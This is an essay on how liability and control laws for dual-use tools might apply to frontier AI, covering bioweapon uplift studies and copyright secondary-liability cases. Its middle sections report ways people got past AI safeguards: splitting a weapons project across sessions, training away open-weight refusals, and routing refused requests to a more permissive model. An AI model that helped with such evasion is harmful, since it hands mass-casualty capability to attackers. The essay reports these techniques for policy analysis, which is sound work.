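# Legal tests for general-purpose tools with harmful uses, compared for frontier AI

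## What is the difficulty with a tool that is almost always used well?

A dual-use tool is a product or service with both lawful and harmful uses, such as kitchen knives, fertiliser, encryption software and the AI models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Courts and legislatures have often had to decide what the supplier of such a tool owes to people hurt by a few of its customers, and they have reached quite different answers for different products. The question now arises for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because a model that helps millions of people with biology homework might also help someone build a biological weapon.

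Two obvious ways to judge a dual-use tool are by the share of its use that is lawful and by its expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. The two measures usually agree, and a hammer does well on both, but they can also lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose that 1,000 people buy a gadget for opening subway gates, and that 500 of them use it once to dodge a $3 fare. The gadget does badly on the first measure because half of its use is unlawful, but the total harm is only $1,500. Now suppose that only one user in ten million misuses a product, but that the misuse could kill a million people. Almost all of the product's use is lawful, yet its expected harm might make it one of the most dangerous products on the market.

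### A worked case

An example with invented numbers illustrates the conflict. Suppose an AI model has 1 billion users, and each year 100 of them try to make a biological weapon. The model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Assume for simplicity that each success kills 1 million people and that the same 100 people would have tried without the model.

| | Without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
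|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Chance of a catastrophe per year | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The harmful users are 100 out of 1 billion, or 1 in 10 million, and the share would be even smaller if we counted conversations instead of people. Yet the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, which is 100 attempts, times an added 2 in 100,000 chance of success, times 1 million deaths per success. If the developer signed up another billion law-abiding users, the share of harmful users would fall by half, but the expected deaths would stay at 2,000. So a supplier can improve its share of lawful use by selling to more lawful users, without making anyone safer.

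No actual year would look like the average, because almost every year would have no deaths and a very rare one would have a million. The model adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, which is about one extra catastrophe every 500 years. Even counting the attacks that would have succeeded without the model, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 97%. During those years there is no victim to bring a claim, so a court has nothing to judge. The record of deaths also wouldn't show whether the developer had been careful, since a developer that doubled the risk would most likely have the same clean record as one that halved it.

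Whether the model should be on the market still depends on its benefits. Two thousand expected deaths a year among a billion users is two per million users, and a model that speeds up medical research might well save more lives than that. If so, a ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. A narrower measure, such as refusing a small set of questions about pathogens, might remove most of the danger and keep most of the benefit. A sensible rule therefore has to weigh particular precautions rather than judge the product as a whole.

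The gap between 1 and 3 in 100,000 is the model's *uplift*, which is how much the tool increases a person's chance of achieving something. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares what a user can do with a frontier model against what search engines, public documents and ordinary software already allow. It proposes to express uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. In the worked case, the ratio of the chances of success is 3. But expected harm also depends on the starting chance, the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If the same 100 people started with a 10% chance each and the model raised it to 30%, the ratio would still be 3, but there would be 20 extra successful attacks every year.

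### How far-fetched are the numbers?

The user count is now realistic, as OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly active users for ChatGPT. The other figures are much harder to estimate, but people have made serious attempts at similar calculations.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of scientific training by the fraction who could make a virus, the fraction who would escape detection, the fraction who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Without advanced AI help, Righetti puts the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15%, with 2,000 expected deaths a year. A second estimate assumes that AI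 systems help produce workable attack plans and enable a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus like influenza. With no new safeguards, the chance rises to 1.0% and the expected deaths to 14,000. That death estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimate rose from 2,000 expected deaths to 8,000.

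A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots), reported similar figures for a broader danger. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI had several hypothetical capabilities.

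These estimates are judgements about imagined capabilities, and how much present models help is a separate, empirical question. Still, the worked case looks fairly modest by comparison, because its yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, a smaller increase than in any of the estimates. It also favours the model by holding the number of attempts at 100, whereas Righetti assumed that more people would try if they had better tools.

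Some developers already reason from expected harm. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential because one attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare. It rated the risk that its models would help people produce known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible.

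### What the supplier knew or wanted

The attacker in the worked case is a criminal under any legal system. The difficult matter is *secondary liability*, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. It often depends on the supplier's state of mind, and lawyers rank states of mind on a ladder. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, has four rungs. From the bottom, for a person whose conduct leads to some harmful result, they are:

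- **Negligence.** The person should be aware of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and is not, and the failure is a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take.
- **Recklessness.** The person is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow.
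- **Purpose.** Bringing about the result is the person's conscious object.

Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so where a statute requires recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is also enough. In civil courts, negligence generally means only an ordinary failure to take reasonable care.

The developer in the worked case does not want anyone to die, which rules out purpose. Whether it has knowledge is harder to settle. A developer with a billion users can be practically certain that a few of them will attempt something terrible, without knowing which ones. It is nowhere near practically certain that any of them will succeed, because the chance of that is 0.3% a year. That leaves recklessness and negligence, which depend heavily on whether an extra 0.2% counts as a "substantial" risk. The increase looks small as a probability but not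 as 2,000 expected deaths. The Code refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, which seems to allow either reading, and the word "unjustifiable" makes the benefits to everyone else relevant.

### Acting before the harm or after it

Laws on dual-use tools also differ in when they apply. *Liability after harm* makes someone pay, or punishes them, once harm has occurred. *Advance control*, such as a licence, a ban or a duty to check buyers, applies before any harm. An advantage of liability is that nobody needs permission to sell or use the product. Its weakness in the worked case is that a developer could trade for decades without facing a claim, then face one for a million deaths that is far larger than it could pay.

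Advance control restricts honest users too, because the supplier often cannot tell them apart from malicious ones. In one recent incident, someone asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to change how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, reported that the company accepted that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments as well as to a more dangerous virus. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research in its biological cases was legitimate, and it chose caution because missing a real attempt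 could do so much harm. Its newer models restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, which presumably turns away some vaccine researchers.

Anthropic could block that request because Claude is a *hosted model*, which means it runs on its developer's servers. The developer can monitor use, refuse requests and cut off users, but this control is incomplete. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its aims and split the work across many sessions, and the safeguards stopped many, but not all, of its requests. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude.

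An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a release is irreversible. Websites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the file still has it. Users can also remove the model's refusals with a little further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can no longer see who is using the model or trace misuse to its source. It also notes that running and retraining the largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, so well-resourced groups are likely to pose most of the misuse risk at the frontier.

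But openness also has large benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who could never afford to train such a model, speakers of languages that big companies neglect, and organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own machines. All of them are lawful users who would lose the model under a rule against release.

The worked case therefore has two versions, one hosted and one open-weight, with the same numbers in both. In practice the uplift would probably differ, since only the hosted developer can keep improving its safeguards after release. Holding the numbers fixed shows how much a legal test depends on the developer's continuing control.

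### The laws and the questions to put to them

Several bodies of law already deal with dual-use tools. Under copyright law's *staple-article* doctrine, sellers of an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses are not liable for its misuse merely because they sold it, but they can be liable for *inducement*, which means actively encouraging buyers to use it unlawfully. *Aiding and abetting* law covers people who knowingly and substantially help someone else commit a wrong, intending it to succeed. American firearms law protects gun makers from many lawsuits over shootings but requires licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers. Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. A *list-based control* covers only items on an official list, while a *catch-all control* depends on the purpose or the user, whether or not the item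 is listed. Chemical controls cover *precursors*, ingredients that have lawful uses but are also needed to make a prohibited product. Suppliers must often carry out a *customer check*, verifying who a buyer is and why they want the chemical before supplying it. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause carelessly, and some newer statutes place safety duties directly on AI developers.

These laws grew up around very different products, so comparing them takes a common set of questions.

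1. **What triggers the test?** It might be the share of lawful use, the supplier's state of mind, an entry on a list or a suspicious buyer. In the worked case some of these triggers would be present from the first day and others perhaps never.
2. **Does severity count?** Under some tests a million deaths and a pirated film go through the same analysis.
3. **Does it act before the harm?** With a 0.2% added chance of catastrophe a year, a purely backward-looking test would usually have nothing to work on.
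4. **What does it cost lawful users?** There are 10 million users for each one who attempts an attack, so even a small burden on each of them adds up. Ten minutes of identity checks for a billion people is about 19,000 years of waiting.
5. **Does it still work once the weights are public?** A duty to cut off suspicious customers, for instance, does nothing about a customer who already has a copy.

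## How much do current models help someone make a biological weapon?

The worked case assumes that a model triples a would-be attacker's chance of success. Nobody can measure that effect directly, because the experiment would need people trying to make a weapon. Researchers instead give volunteers safe tasks that require similar knowledge or skill, let some of them use AI, and compare the results. So far, AI has helped novices a lot with tasks done at a computer and much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

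### At the laboratory bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly split 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in the summer of 2025, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who scored their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

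Three of the tasks formed the core of the sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial also had a good chance of missing a real benefit. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, which lowered the power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the power would have been 73%. A trial like this would therefore miss an effect close to the one in the worked case about a quarter of the time.

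The AI group looked better on single steps. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is only suggestive, and the range includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

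AI could help at nearly every step of a project without a trial of this size showing a clear effect on how many people finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has five stages and a novice has a 55% chance of passing each one. About 5% of novices will finish. If AI raises each chance to 60%, about 8% will finish. In a group of 77, that is six people instead of four, a difference too small for the trial to detect reliably.

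The completion rates are not estimates of how many novices could make a weapon, either. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to find first, and they did the tasks separately, not as one project.

An earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons and research centre, tested ten employees with no laboratory experience on a biology task. Some had only the internet, and others also had OpenAI's o1 model. The results somewhat favoured the AI group, but with only ten people they are very weak evidence.

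### At the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on written and programming tasks. Novices worked through eight sets of difficult biology problems with either several AI models or only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI multiplied their odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

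Experts working without AI had also taken four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. On a test of practical virology, the novices with AI scored 28%, the experts 22% and the novices without AI 5%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

In one long virology task, novices with AI had no advantage, scoring 53% compared with 58% for those without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding and understanding the right literature, which matters for a law that compares what a model provides with what is already public.

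The study has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did most of the question sets, and another 47 with science and programming experience typically did one task each. All participants knew whether they had access to AI. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, which they take as evidence that the safeguards barely work. The figure only shows that few people reported difficulty, and exam-style questions presumably trigger fewer refusals than an open request for help with a weapon.

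### Why knowledge and bench skill come apart

The usual explanation is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people learn by watching and doing rather than reading. The ratings from Hong's participants seem to support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or a steady hand look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

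In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including on which materials to choose, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A novice cannot easily tell good advice from bad, so an error that would barely slow a scientist could delay a novice by weeks. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models may already have removed some of it, and the 2025 result would be a poor guide to how much current models help.

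The novices also used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often outscored the people using them. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. However, heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. People may well get better at using the models with practice.

Researchers disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. One result from Hong's trial supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it in eight weeks. But nearly everyone failed the other core tasks.

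### Newer models

Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with new AI models. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and setting it up took four people more than a year. Most evidence about 2026 models therefore comes from developers, who test their own products before release, usually by asking people to write plans.

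*RSP Evaluations*, an April 2026 summary of such tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports the results of a virology planning trial. Participants who used the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. None of the participants who used the new model produced a complete protocol. For an attacker, the new model is a clear improvement, but a plan with four critical errors would still fail.

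By September 2026 Anthropic was assessing Claude Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic said it was hard to be sure, but it treated the model as past that threshold and applied the matching safeguards. A model meets the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

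These conclusions rely on the opinions of a few specialists. Biologists who worked with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemists, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. When experts disagree that much, whether a model meets a legal threshold such as "significantly help" could depend on whom the developer asks.

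In a smaller exercise, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The company found no statistically significant difference between the two groups and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The exercise doesn't support that conclusion, because without a group using only the internet it couldn't measure how much either model adds. With so few participants, it may show only that one model is not dramatically better than the other. The laboratory trials Reflection has begun for more capable models should be more informative.

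Tests of a chatbot may also understate what the same model can do as part of a larger system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a model can become more capable when software lets it plan, use other tools and act on the results. Such software can also produce help that the model would refuse to give if asked directly.

### Novices or trained scientists?

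Most of the trials have used novices, and some critics think this is the wrong group to study, partly because a small relative gain for an expert can add more danger than a large one for a novice. Suppose a model raises a malicious virologist's chance of success from 10% to 15%, and a malicious novice's from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The novice's chance triples, but it rises by only 0.002 percentage points, compared with 5 for the virologist. Helping one such virologist therefore adds as much danger as helping 2,500 such novices.

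Trained people can also get more out of the model. Anthropic's testers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. In a separate exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with doctorates, two of whom specialised in plant disease, with people skilled in using AI, and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Five teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that AI can help a scientist move into an unfamiliar field, which is what a small weapons team short of specialists would want.

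The main reason to worry about novices is that there are far more of them than virologists. A virologist has also spent years among colleagues who might notice something strange, and has a career to lose. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route needs only basic skills, a modest improvement in AI advice could bring it within reach of a very large group.

The disagreement is over how many people in each group would attempt an attack and how much a model would add to their chances of success. The trials can provide evidence only on the second question, and both laboratory trials recruited only novices. Righetti, writing for METR, wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to score.

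The answer affects how much a law would interfere with legitimate work. A rule aimed at novices could restrict a fairly narrow set of questions about known weapons, which few honest users need to ask, while a rule aimed at trained scientists would mostly restrict the people who develop vaccines and medicines.

### Users whose purpose nobody can see

Researchers running a trial know who the participants are and what they are trying to do, but a developer usually knows neither of these things about its users. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support a biological weapon, including the blocked grant application on the chikungunya virus. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Safety filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to the weakest models,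 whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical.

The filters interfered less in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5, a recent model, draft an entire grant application on virus research in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Two more researchers worked on toxins that might become medicines or poisons, and Claude helped them with little interference from the filters. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds.

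Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using American AI. Outsiders cannot determine whether he is right, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

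Any law that depends on the user's purpose will have this problem, and better monitoring would solve only part of it, because some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A court could read every message such a scientist sent and find only a sincere interest in a vaccine.

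Anthropic had much better evidence about where the users were than about what their research was for. It banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, so it did not need to prove the purpose of the research. Bans also have limits. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application was back within days, and arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

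The company concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later model, access is currently limited to organisations that the company has vetted. This customer check partly replaces judging what someone intends with the easier task of checking who they are, so it would not have caught a Biopreparat scientist at a respectable institute.

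### What forecasters expect

Since the trials cannot show how many people would attempt an attack, estimates of the overall danger have to rely on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the 2025 survey of 46 experts, whose median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI let half of all non-experts synthesise a live virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed two safeguards: closed model weights with strong protection against users who try to trick the model, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

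The experts expected the two safeguards together to remove about 90% of the added risk. Only the DNA screening would still be available for an open-weight model.

Such forecasts may be unreliable. Most of the same experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

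Forecasters, by contrast, overestimated how well people using AI would do at laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of Hong's trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists predicted 40%, so their knowledge of laboratories apparently did not make them more accurate than people chosen for their forecasting record, who predicted 16%.

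Learning the result changed their view of the danger only slightly. Among those who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of an AI group to finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a future trial found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and intent.

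### What a lawmaker can rely on

A lawmaker can safely assume that AI gives novices substantial help with written biology tasks, and that the models of mid-2025 helped them less in the laboratory than written test scores suggested. Hong's trial does not prove that today's models are harmless, because the models it tested are more than a year old and it could have missed a sizeable benefit even from those. No comparable study has measured how much the models of late 2026 help novices or trained scientists in a laboratory.

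With this much uncertainty, a great deal depends on who bears the burden of proof. On the present evidence, a regulator probably could not show that a particular model substantially raises the chance of an attack, and the developer probably could not show that it does not.

Righetti's proposal for METR is to run laboratory trials about twice a year and tighten safeguards if the results are bad. That could work for a hosted model, provided that a few months of extra risk are tolerable. For an open-weight model, the results would have to arrive before release, and developers typically plan to launch a model only days or weeks after finishing it.

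## Does a large share of lawful use excuse the maker?

In American copyright law, a large share of lawful use usually excuses the maker under the staple-article doctrine. Customers who copy films or music without permission commit infringement, but the company that sold them the equipment is normally not liable. A developer facing a claim over an attack like the one in the worked case would want a court to apply this rule. But judges developed it for disputes about lost royalties, and some of their reasons don't apply to a danger of mass death.

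### From patents to video recorders

The rule comes from patent law. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention, and infringers often buy the parts from someone else. Suppose a patented coffee machine needs a dozen ordinary screws and an oddly shaped valve that fits nothing else. A company that knowingly sells the valve to makers of illegal copies is plainly contributing to infringement. The company that sells the screws is contributing too, but stopping it would give the patent owner control over the market for screws, which the owner did not invent.

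In 1952, Congress made sellers liable for supplying a material part of a patented invention if they know that the part is specially made or adapted for infringement, and the part is not a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use" (now 35 U.S.C. 271(c)). Section 271(b) makes anyone who actively induces infringement liable.

The Copyright Act has no equivalent, so in 1984 the Supreme Court applied the patent rule to copyright. Universal and Disney had sued Sony over the Betamax, the first video recorder for home use. They argued that viewers infringed copyright by recording broadcasts, and that Sony was liable for contributing to that infringement, which is called *contributory infringement*. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that the justices first voted 5-4 against Sony. Then Justice O'Connor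 had second thoughts, the Court heard the arguments again, and Sony won 5-4. The United States had about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and companies had sold about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

As Ochoa points out, the majority worded its test differently in three consecutive sentences. Selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes". The product need "merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". And the question for the Betamax was whether it was capable of "commercially significant" ones. These wordings could lead to different verdicts. A new product may be capable of substantial lawful uses before it is widely used. A free program that helps a few hundred historians might have a substantial lawful use with no commercial significance. Later courts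 and commentators usually repeat the second wording, which is very easy to satisfy.

The Betamax met this test in two ways. Some copyright owners had no objection to recording, including the four major American sports leagues and the children's television host Mr. Rogers. The Court also held that recording a broadcast to watch later was lawful even without the owner's permission.

One reason to excuse a maker whose product is merely capable of lawful use is that a company launching a product often can't predict how people will use it. A FindLaw commentary on a later case explains that if the law depended on a product's principal use, the company would be taking a legal risk it could not control. Another reason is that copyright owners often ask a court to stop sales altogether, which would have denied the Betamax to families recording Mr. Rogers as well as to pirates.

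### Could the supplier have prevented it cheaply?

The Betamax test gives a supplier no reason to prevent misuse, even when prevention would be easy. The federal appeals judge Richard Posner tried to fix this in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003). Aimster ran an internet service for swapping files, many of them copyrighted songs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *7th Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Shutting Down Aimster* (2003) reports that Posner rejected the argument that the Betamax rule covers products but not services. Aimster still lost because it offered no evidence that anyone used its system for substantial lawful purposes, and Posner upheld an order that shut the service down while the case continued.

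He added a cost-benefit test, which the technology blog Freedom to Tinker describes as a limited duty to redesign a service. If the infringing uses are substantial, the provider must show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. Suppose infringement on a file-sharing service costs record companies $5 million a year, and a $200,000 filter would prevent $4 million of that loss. The provider would have to install the filter. It would not have to if the only effective filter cost $20 million or also blocked most of the lawful files.

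Soocher (2003) notes in *Bit Parts* that the record companies wanted a tougher rule than Posner's: they regarded a provider's ability to prevent infringement as decisive, whereas he treated it as one factor. Even so, Posner's approach could have been harder on Sony. He observed that Sony might have reduced infringement by changing the design of its recorder, whose fast-forward button let viewers skip the advertisements that paid for the programmes.

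### When the maker wants the misuse

Napster, the best-known early service for swapping music, kept a central index of its users' files, so it could block infringing songs. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that it was probably liable for failing to do so, and Napster shut down. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed software that worked without a central index, so neither company could control what people did with the software once they had it. A federal appeals court excused both companies under the Betamax rule, because their software was capable of substantial lawful uses.

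The U.S. Supreme Court (2005) reversed that decision in *MGM v. Grokster*. It held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product also has lawful uses. The evidence of that aim was strong. Both companies had courted former Napster users, who they knew wanted free music. Neither had tried to develop a filter for infringing files. Both made money from advertisements, so their income rose with use, most of which was infringing. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

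In a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result), Justice Breyer compared the lawful shares in the two cases. The film companies' own expert had found that 75% of the files available through Grokster were infringing and another 15% were probably infringing, which left about 10%. For the video recorder, copyright owners had authorised about 9% of recording for later viewing. On these numbers, the share of lawful use cannot explain why Sony won and Grokster lost.

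However, the comparison makes Grokster look better than it should, because the 9% covers only recordings that the copyright owners had authorised. The Court in the Betamax case held that recording for later viewing was lawful even without authorisation, so the recorder's total lawful share must have been much higher. The expert also counted the files available, not how often people downloaded them. Counting downloads might have given quite a different figure.

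The justices disagreed about how much lawful use the Betamax rule requires. Justice Ginsburg thought Grokster's evidence of lawful use was too weak, while Justice Breyer feared that a stricter standard would weaken the protection for new technology. The majority did not settle the question, because the companies' evident purpose was enough to decide the case. Tech Insider's *Grokster Loses* reproduces the passage in which the majority declined to give "a more quantified description" of the balance.

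### A billion dollars for internet access

Neither company in *Grokster* knew which user was copying which song. Over the next two decades, copyright owners sued suppliers who had been told which users were copying, and the dispute ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026.

Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. This time Sony was on the copyright owners' side. Sony Music and other record companies hired a firm to trace illegal copying to individual internet connections, and in about two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox's 13-step policy began with warnings, moved on to suspensions and could end with the loss of the account. During that period Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and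 suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court set the award aside but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because the company had kept serving customers it knew would infringe again. For more than 50 years, lower courts had allowed such claims against anyone who knowingly and materially contributed to infringement.

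The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or that the service is "tailored to" infringement. A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use, which amounts to failing the Betamax test. Internet access has many lawful uses, and Cox had discouraged infringement, though weakly, so it was not liable even though it knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it.

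Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off too many other claims. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, where a court can sometimes infer intent from what the supplier knew. Her example is a person who hands someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox had no such certainty, because each notice identified only an internet connection, not the person using it. The infringer might be anyone in a household, a neighbour with the password, or one of thousands of customers of a smaller internet company that bought its access from Cox.

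Her main objection was that the majority's rule goes too far. Under that rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who says a competitor has just cut him off after years of piracy. She also thought the rule made the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 nearly pointless. That statute protects internet providers from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that faces almost no risk of liability has little reason to seek that protection. Thomas answered that the statute only creates defences and does not make anyone liable.

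### Is a service like a video recorder?

Ochoa, a law professor, criticises the majority for turning two recognised ways of proving liability into the only two, with almost no explanation. Thomas cites a three-justice concurrence for the word "tailored", but the word doesn't appear in it. Ochoa's most important objection for AI is that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Once Sony had sold a Betamax, it had no further dealings with the buyer and no way of telling whether that buyer would infringe. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it can learn that a particular customer is infringing and must then decide whether to keep serving that customer.

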